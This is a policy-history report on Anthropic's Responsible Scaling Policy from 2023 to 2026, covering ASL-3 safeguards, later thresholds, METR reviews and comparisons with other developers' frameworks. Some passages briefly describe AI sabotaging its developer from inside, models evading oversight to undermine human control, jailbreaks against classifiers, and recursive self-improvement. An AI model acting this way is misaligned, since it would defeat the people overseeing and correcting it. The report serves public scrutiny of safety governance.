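*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted that exact safeguards were hard to choose in advance, but expressed concern that so much now depended on procedure, when the procedure was largely for the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy to decide. In 2023, Anthropic had also promised a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once the research organisation RAND published a report on protecting model weights. RAND published the report in May 2024, and one commenter complained that the list never appeared. The commenter later softened this criticism, partly after seeing Anthropic's non-binding plans and partly because another reader argued that binding promises about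 particular controls would waste resources when nobody yet knew which would work best. The commenter added that strong promises about outcomes would need an outside auditor. Anthropic planned a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but had not committed to having an outside auditor judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

### March and May 2025: the promise goes, and insiders go out of scope

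Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) finally added thresholds above those for ASL-3. It renamed the existing weapons threshold CBRN-3 and added CBRN-4 for models that could substantially help a moderately funded state programme. Anthropic defined this as enabling a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to come close to a world-class state weapons team. The policy also split the AI research threshold into two, numbered 4 and 5, with the higher one covering dramatic acceleration of that research.

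Anthropic's policy left most of the ASL-4 safeguards undefined. Anthropic expected the CBRN-4 threshold to require them and said it would describe them in a future update. For the higher research threshold, it set the goal of protecting against theft by states and suggested that even this might not be enough.

Anthropic withdrew the iterative commitment in the changelog at the end of the same document. It said that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so promising to define each level in advance would add unnecessary complexity. Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Elsewhere in the document, it promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before it trained or released a model that reached that threshold. The company could therefore reach one tier before it had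 written the safeguards for the next.

The policy's structure supports the stated reason. The weapons threshold required both ASL-3 security and ASL-3 deployment safeguards, while the lower research threshold required only the security, plus a written case about the model's own goals. A model could need only one half of ASL-3, which made it unclear when the company had "reached" that level. This is a good argument against making one promise for a whole level, but a weaker one against writing tests early for each threshold. Writing them early would have kept most of the original promise's value.

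On 14 May, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must protect against. Sophisticated insiders are staff who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

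The changelog gives reasons for both thresholds that required the standard. The weapons threshold concerned many people getting hold of an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they added little risk. The research threshold mostly concerned AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

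However, a single thief who posted the weights online would give many people a model without safeguards, so the risk is not necessarily small just because few insiders are capable of stealing them. The timing also looks bad, since Anthropic activated the standard eight days later. Staff may have found during final preparations that they could not meet the old wording, but the company has given only the reasons above.

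### ASL-3 comes into use

Anthropic announced the activation on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), when it released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2 to suffice. But it had improved on related biological tasks, and after its release the company decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model whether or not they proved necessary.

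Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of these tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it said its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, was not close to the threshold.

One of the tests was a controlled trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute found no comparable trial at the six other AI companies it checked.

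The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that the expert testers saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But both new models made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. On short computational biology tasks, Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7.

Three weeks later, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether such tests measure the danger at all, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic's threshold concerns what an attacker with funding could achieve in up to a year. A two-day planning exercise covers a small part of that, and it doesn't test whether anybody could carry out the plan.

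Anthropic called the activation precautionary because it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule this out. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company added that it wanted to develop and test the safeguards before it needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. The step was less voluntary than "precautionary" can suggest, because since October 2024 the policy had required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that Anthropic could not show to be far enough below the threshold.

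The main new deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read a conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of dangerous answers. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. It focused on these because it expected an attacker to need repeated help over a long period, and it did not try to block single, widely available facts. Slower systems checked conversations afterwards, and outside researchers could earn rewards for finding jailbreaks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate work.

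Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. Most followed established practice at other companies, such as blocking unapproved software on staff computers. An unusual one limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model weights. Because a large model's weights take up a lot of storage, the limit would make them slower to steal and give security staff more time to notice. Anthropic called this control preliminary and had not mentioned it in the October 2024 plans.

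Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to need 5–10% of its staff, and it reported 5.2%. A year earlier, it had put the figure at around 8% and expected it to grow, according to a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The later figure may be lower because the company counted differently or hired faster in other departments.

### The dispute over the ASL-4 promise

On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of abandoning one of its earliest promises. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, Lovely argued that the policy of 14 May did not define ASL-4. He accepted that a company may update a safety plan as it learns, but objected that Anthropic had gone back on a commitment without clearly telling the public, and he asked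 what such a commitment was worth.

A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The levels now stood for increasingly strict safeguards, and the company no longer had to define future ones in advance. Anthropic had published its old policies with descriptions of the major changes. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy had to propose a change, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable.

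After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely included this reply but responded that the 2023 promise had also covered the tests that would give warning of ASL-4, and that these were still missing. He also corrected his account of the disclosure. The main web page did not mention that Anthropic had removed the promise, but it linked to a marked-up copy of the policy that discussed the change.

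The documents support parts of both accounts. Anthropic's web page entry for March 2025 mentions the new commitment to review thresholds but leaves out the old one. The end of the policy itself states that Anthropic had "decided not to maintain" the old commitment and gives the reason. Anthropic disclosed the change in writing more than seven weeks before the release, but in a place where few people would look. It seems fair to say that Anthropic made the change "quietly", but not that it did so "secretly".

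The Anthropic spokesperson's first reply was weaker than the later one. The October 2024 revision redefined the levels, but in it Anthropic still promised to set thresholds for ASL-4, and it did not withdraw the general promise until March 2025. By the time of the later reply, Anthropic had published the ASL-4 thresholds.

Anthropic had written the triggers for the next tier before it used ASL-3, but it had not published the tests and had written almost none of the safeguards. Under the second wording of the 2023 promise, the tests were the main thing it owed. That wording also set the deadline at the first warning from the ASL-3 tests, so arguing that nobody had shown Opus 4 to be dangerous would not have helped much.

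Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the promise. But a promise to define the next level by a certain point matters most as that point approaches, and Anthropic withdrew this one after Sonnet 3.7 had given the company reason to expect that a model needing ASL-3 might come soon. Nobody outside Anthropic could block the change, and the policy carried no penalty beyond damage to the company's reputation.

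### How much of the 2023 version of ASL-3 survived

The table compares the ASL-3 that Anthropic described in September 2023 with the one it put into use 20 months later.

| Part of ASL-3 | September 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse trigger | Model substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as the main concerns | Kept for CBRN weapons, and limited to help for people with basic technical training |
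| Self-copying trigger | Model passes half of a set of tasks | A checkpoint that leads to more tests |
| Timing of tests | Every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, with a sixfold buffer | Every fourfold increase or six months, with no fixed buffer |
| Security outcome | Non-state attackers unlikely to succeed; states only at significant expense | Kept for most non-state attackers; excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and insiders with access to the weights |
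| Secrecy about training methods | Staff learn only what they need to know | In the non-binding plans only |
| Expert attacks before release | Many dozens of hours on each subject, and the experts must fail | Realistic attackers highly unlikely to succeed consistently; no set hours |
| Automated detection of misuse | An addition to training the model to refuse | The central safeguard |
| Records of use | At least 30 days | As long as necessary |
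| Exemptions for vetted users | In limited cases | Kept |
| Repairs after a jailbreak | Prompt, for example within half the time an attacker would need | Kept, with a target of days to weeks |
| Pause rule | Pause training until containment measures are ready | Interim measures allowed if they give the same assurance |

The exact figures lasted least well. Anthropic dropped the 50% pass mark, the 1% rule, the sixfold buffer and the 30-day minimum, and doubled the three-month interval, but kept the fourfold step. It had set the size of the buffer before anyone knew how to measure it.

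Most of the kinds of control stayed the same, but their relative importance changed. In 2023 Anthropic described automated detection as an extra layer behind the model's own refusals. By 2025 it considered the classifiers central, because they made universal jailbreaks much harder to find. A binding list from 2023 would not have ruled out the classifiers, but it might have led Anthropic to put money and staff into the wrong layer.

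Anthropic kept the required outcomes but weakened them. The 2023 wording required that experts fail in their attempts to get around the safeguards. By May 2025 outside researchers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had remedies. Under a strict reading of the original wording, the release might have had to wait. The newer wording, that attackers should not succeed consistently, is probably closer to what any developer could achieve, but it gives the company more room to decide that it has passed.

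The vague trigger about misuse outlasted the precise one about self-copying and eventually put ASL-3 into use. The self-copying trigger got its precision from a list of tasks that Anthropic had always called placeholders, so this is weak evidence against precise triggers in general. It does suggest that an early trigger lasts longer when its drafters understand the harm they want to prevent than when they mainly have something convenient to measure.

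Defining ASL-3 early also gave Anthropic time to prepare. In 2023 the company predicted that the requirements might start to matter within a year or two and would take substantial effort to meet. It had already begun work on the security measures. The prediction was accurate, and the safeguards were ready by the time Opus 4 was. Geneticists in 1976 had used the EK2 definition similarly, as a target to build toward.

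Anthropic did not give itself the same lead time for ASL-4, although it had expected that level's security measures to need years of planning. Version 2.2 of the policy gave few details of these measures beyond protection against theft by states, and it stayed in force until Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

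## From prescribed safeguards to arguments for safety: Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic had written almost nothing about the safeguards for ASL-4, and in February 2026 it dropped its plan to list them. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy still sets thresholds for models that do not exist yet. A developer whose model reaches one is supposed to make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but may choose its own controls. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In November it disclosed that it had reached the threshold that carries the strictest recommendations.

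### Thresholds without lists of controls

Anthropic set four thresholds in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- AI that helps better-equipped teams to make novel weapons of these kinds
- AI that an organisation relies on so heavily that the system could plausibly commit sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely
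- AI that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself

For each threshold, Anthropic describes the dangers a developer's argument must cover. At the first threshold, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the model's weights. At the last, the argument must also cover dangers from states, the developer's staff up to the chief executive, and the AI systems themselves. The policy still lists controls, but only as guesses about what such an argument "will likely require".

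Anthropic kept the term "ASL" for safeguards already in use. It had found lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models. It also said it could not yet give much detail about which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It therefore set the trigger and the required outcome early and left the choice of controls open.

For class A1, the Defense Department also asked for evidence and added no new features, but it listed five things a manufacturer had to do. Anthropic does not define a strong argument. It concedes that developers may disagree about what makes one good, and thinks third parties should eventually judge. For now, its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether Anthropic's own assessment is adequate.

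When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from it without explanation, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Anthropic also dropped the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, and with it a promise to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risks at that threshold.

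### Company plans and industry recommendations

For each threshold, the policy lists in one column what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and in another what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do. The two can differ widely, as the row on novel weapons shows. The table paraphrases version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
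|---|---|---|
| A well-resourced team could use the model to develop and use a novel weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse, work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to the likeliest routes to such weapons; advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to these threats | A strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm; probably safeguards that even well-resourced attackers cannot reliably defeat, and security at roughly RAND's Security Level 4 |

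Security Level 4 is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights, but ASL-3 does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically. Under its own plan, Anthropic could therefore run a model at this threshold with much weaker security than it recommends.

The gap varies by row. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations for the simpler weapons and for sabotage, but makes no such prediction for novel weapons. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot guarantee that such advanced AI will be safe.

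Even the trigger in this row has changed. In February it required a model to give significant help to expert-backed teams, with possible damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May Anthropic lowered the required damage to a level comparable with COVID-19, which made that part of the test easier to meet. But the model now had to replace a scarce specialist, which probably made the other part harder.

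Anthropic sets out its nearer-term, nonbinding goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company publicly grades its own progress and says it will try to avoid lowering a goal simply because it cannot reach it. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and riskier internal ones, including its reasons for going ahead. If those reasons depend heavily on the claim that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

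The policy requires outside review in only two cases. The first is when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions so serious that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The second, which Anthropic added in April, is when the Trust requests a review. Williams and Freund welcomed the reports because no other leading developer explains its decisions about internal models in a structured way. They also noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

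### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic's 2023 pause rule depended on the company's own safeguards, and the new rule also depends on its competitors. Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold.

The first is a clear lead. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

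The second case is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a clearly better one that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

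Suppose that three competitors approach the threshold at about the same time as Anthropic, but only two of them can make a strong argument. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Neither would apply if the third competitor were merely secretive, because Anthropic would lack the evidence it needs. A close race that includes one careless or secretive company is plausible.

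In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, which keeps the option open without committing the company to pause. Williams and Freund describe the overall change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it might relax if rivals did not match them, but now it starts from looser ones and tightens them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

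### Ambiguous thresholds

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR devise the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. He and the company defended it on three grounds: nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold, preparing for ASL-4 gave staff bad incentives, and Anthropic could not put the higher safeguards in place alone.

Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would serve as shared evidence. The company would add safeguards, publish its findings, and use them to persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, its models came close to the thresholds without clearly passing them.

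Anthropic's main example was biology. The models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such a trial ends.

Karnofsky made the same point about ASL-3. More than nine months after Anthropic activated those safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was real. He expected companies to spend a long time unable to show either that their models were safe or that they were dangerous. He thought a company that paused alone during that time would appear to be raising a false alarm.

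The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that much of the work on testing models assumed that a bad result would force a company to act, and that the tests lose this function if even Anthropic falls back on general impressions once a model passes the tests for dangerous capabilities. He also quotes Chris Painter of METR, who feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly without any single moment that causes alarm.

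The history of ASL-3 partly supports the critics. Anthropic never established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, but it had the safeguards in use on the day it released the model. So an ambiguous threshold may still work well enough to trigger a company's own precautions, even if it is useless for persuading a government.

But this works only if the precautions are not too disruptive. ASL-3 security took about 5% of Anthropic's staff. ASL-4 might have stopped its main work, and few companies would accept that because of a test result nobody could interpret. The ambiguity seems to matter mostly because the next step was so disruptive.

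### Incentives around ASL-4

Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked well for ASL-3. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required strong protection against jailbreaks. Many others then had to cooperate. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners offering the models on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. The target was difficult, but staff could see how to reach it.

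He saw no such urgency about ASL-4. The goals were so far out of reach that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

Karnofsky also worried about the policy's effect on risk assessment. If Anthropic had declared that a model reached one of the higher thresholds, the policy could have forced it to pause alone, which would have hurt the company badly and, in his view, done the public little good. Staff therefore felt strong pressure to conclude that a model lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow.

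One answer is that a binding rule is supposed to create pressure. Mowshowitz argued that the old commitments were enforceable because people would be angry if Anthropic broke them. Anthropic faces no comparable threat if it falls short of a list of aspirations.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, took a more mixed view in comments that Mowshowitz quotes. He agreed that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and he thought people should hold Anthropic to account for breaking its word even if breaking it was the right decision.

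Karnofsky replied that most of the policy's force had come from staff knowing that their leaders had publicly backed a goal and that missing it would be embarrassing. He saw this as a milder pressure than the threat of a pause. He thought more realistic goals might even motivate people better, although he admitted this was an open question.

Anthropic's Drake Thomas conceded more to the critics. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that the company and many of its employees had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by making the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He still considered version 3.0 an improvement, because sharp thresholds tied to specific safeguards had led to bad priorities.

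Karnofsky's argument implies that Anthropic should now be readier to admit that it has crossed a threshold, because the admission is less burdensome, while Mowshowitz's implies that crossing one should now have less effect on what the company does. Both can be true, and Anthropic soon provided a case that could test them.

### Safeguards that one company cannot reach alone

Anthropic used RAND's report on protecting model weights to illustrate the difficulty. RAND described its top standard, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible" and expected reaching it to require help from the national security community. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

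RAND's remark about Security Level 5 does not show that Anthropic's recommendations are out of reach, because Anthropic recommends roughly Level 4 for both novel weapons and automated research. Karnofsky made a broader claim. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect those models from state-backed attackers by then unless the company paused, possibly for years, or restricted its models severely enough to have a similar effect.

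Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training.

Mowshowitz objected that the old policy already dealt with this problem through its exemption for reckless rivals, which was based on the assumption that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. Under the new policy, Anthropic may cross the threshold first, when it may add much more. The objection is serious because an argument for following reckless rivals does not justify going ahead of them.

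Williams and Freund agreed that the competitive problem was real, but thought Anthropic had not followed its own logic, because if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign for regulation harder than it does. They also suggested promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

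Karnofsky argued against a company stopping alone. He thought that in the political climate of 2026, a company that did so would look deluded and would help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thought a company in the lead would be more credible when it proposed that everyone slow down. He did not rule out a unilateral pause in some future circumstances, but did not want to commit to one in advance. These arguments do not explain why Anthropic could not have promised the less demanding measures that Williams and Freund proposed.

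They were cautiously favourable. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and then used the exemption that applied if rivals were reckless, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But their first reaction had been negative, and they still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

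### Three definitions of automated AI research

In February Anthropic defined this threshold as a model's ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. It had used the same test for its higher research threshold since March 2025.

In April Anthropic replaced this with two alternative tests. It would now consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold met if AI progress had reached, or Anthropic expected it to reach, double the rate it would have had without significant help from AI. The second test also required it to be plausible that automated research explained a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

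The policy counts progress as doubled when two years of progress at the baseline rate happen in one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold a year at baseline, which together make a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two years at that rate give 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so progress has doubled when an 81-fold increase takes only one year. An 18-fold increase in a year would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate, because the gains multiply from year to year.

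The policy also distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress, so AI tools that made every researcher twice as productive might still leave the company short of the threshold.

In July Anthropic narrowed the second route. Progress now had to be twice as fast as both the expected rate without AI and the fastest rate that Anthropic had observed without significant AI help over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration had to be likely, not just possible, as in the April version.

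Suppose progress would have fallen to half its former rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. Under the April wording, this might have counted as a doubling, but under the July wording it does not, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

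The February definition at least had the advantage of comparing progress with a fixed historical period that outsiders could study. The later definitions require somebody to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI, which nobody can observe. The July wording brought back a historical comparison, but only as an additional condition.

### METR's reviews

METR questioned Anthropic's safety argument before the company's models neared the threshold. Anthropic's first Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) published the review in May, together with an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

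The judgment in the August report was less clear-cut. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In public, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible.

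METR used one of the private report's leading indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. With the policy's example figures, a factor of 1.97 means about a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. The difference is much smaller than any reasonable margin of error.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by that date, a week after the narrower definition took effect. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

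On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the study between August and October. The team examined test results for released and unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

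If that share is right, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace. The actual pace would then be about 1.7 times the pace without AI, which is less than double. This calculation uses rough figures, but it suggests how METR could find that progress had doubled and still leave open whether Anthropic had met its threshold.

The estimate is also uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the team analysed the tests, and 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up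 other developers.

### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic disclosed its own conclusion in documents for a planned sale of shares to the public. It filed the first, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US securities regulator on 26 October and amended it twice in the next 15 days.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows one paragraph through the three versions. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. The same amendment said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the automated-research threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

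*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on that amendment, adds that Anthropic had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible. The company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model.

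Counting expected progress can set off the trigger earlier. Tests of finished models reveal acceleration only after researchers have done the work that produced it, which may be too late for the trigger to be useful. But outsiders have to trust a forecast. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that the redactions kept it from sharing.

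Some safeguards were in place when Anthropic made the determination. The ASL-3 protections had been in effect since May 2025. Anthropic's plan for this threshold also calls for an outside review of its Risk Reports, and METR had published a review of the automated-research section five days before the determination.

The plan's other measures are more ambitious. Anthropic wants to log all critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also wants research projects aimed at unprecedented security, and internal testers who find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its reward programmes combined. Two days after the determination, Zinner still described these as plans and aims. Protection against theft by states remained a recommendation for the industry.

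The version of the policy in force until February would have required that protection at its higher research threshold. In November, Anthropic could declare an equivalent threshold met without having the protection in place. This fits both Karnofsky's expectation that Anthropic would report more candidly if the consequences were lighter and Mowshowitz's complaint that the consequences had become too light. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it legal reasons to disclose such things regardless of its safety policy.

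It is unclear how much the determination obliges Anthropic to do. The policy's strongest requirements, compulsory outside review and the promises to delay, apply to a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic said it had met the threshold as a company, but did not say that any existing model had crossed it. The promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead also covers a model that it "will imminently develop", so an expected model might count. That promise would still apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

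The company had also shown little interest in slowing down by itself. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the whole industry to slow down, as Brinsa reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did the same. In the November amendment, Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

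## What other AI developers and lawmakers require for tiers not yet reached

OpenAI reached the highest tier of its policy in September 2026, two months before Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold. The policy required OpenAI to halt development of any model at that tier until it had specified suitable safeguards, but listed none. OpenAI worked out the safeguards in August, while some of the model's training continued, and released the model on 3 September.

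Google DeepMind and G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, have left similar gaps in their policies. The European Union asks developers to define at least one tier that their models have not yet reached. California and New York require large developers to publish a policy, but let them choose the tiers.

### The highest tiers written down

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route. OpenAI dropped its earlier "low" and "medium" grades because it didn't use them to make decisions.

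Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from 17 April 2026. Its main triggers, called critical capability levels, cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. The table shows what the two developers have written about some of their highest tiers.

| Developer and area | Tier | Trigger | Outcome | Controls | Pause rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Critical | Model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Risk "sufficiently minimized", during development as well as after release | None specified | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
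| OpenAI, AI research | Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | As for biology | None specified | As for biology |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Nothing above Critical | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Automation level 1 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Acceptable remaining risk, supported by a safety argument; security at about RAND's Level 4 | Examples only | Development may continue only if Google judges security adequate |
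| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | Uplift level 1 | Model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | As for research, but with security a little above RAND's Level 2 | Examples only | As for research |

G42, one of the 12 developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has no row because it has put off defining its next threshold. It promises to define a more advanced threshold once a model reaches an existing one. Under its 2023 promise, Anthropic was supposed to have finished drafting by that point. If a model improves quickly, it could pass the next dangerous point before G42 has defined it.

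Google DeepMind calls each of its levels "level 1", which suggests a longer scale, but it has not written a level 2 for any of them. In version 3.1 it added lower, "tracked" levels instead, for models that might cause significant but not severe harm. One of these covers models that understand their surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control.

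The triggers for AI research are hard to compare. OpenAI's example is a new generation of models in four weeks, five times faster than the 2024 pace, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling of the pace. Google has a separate acceleration level for progress that is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but gives no number. A company whose progress had doubled might meet Anthropic's threshold but would fall well short of OpenAI's, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it met Google's.

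### Safeguards left for later

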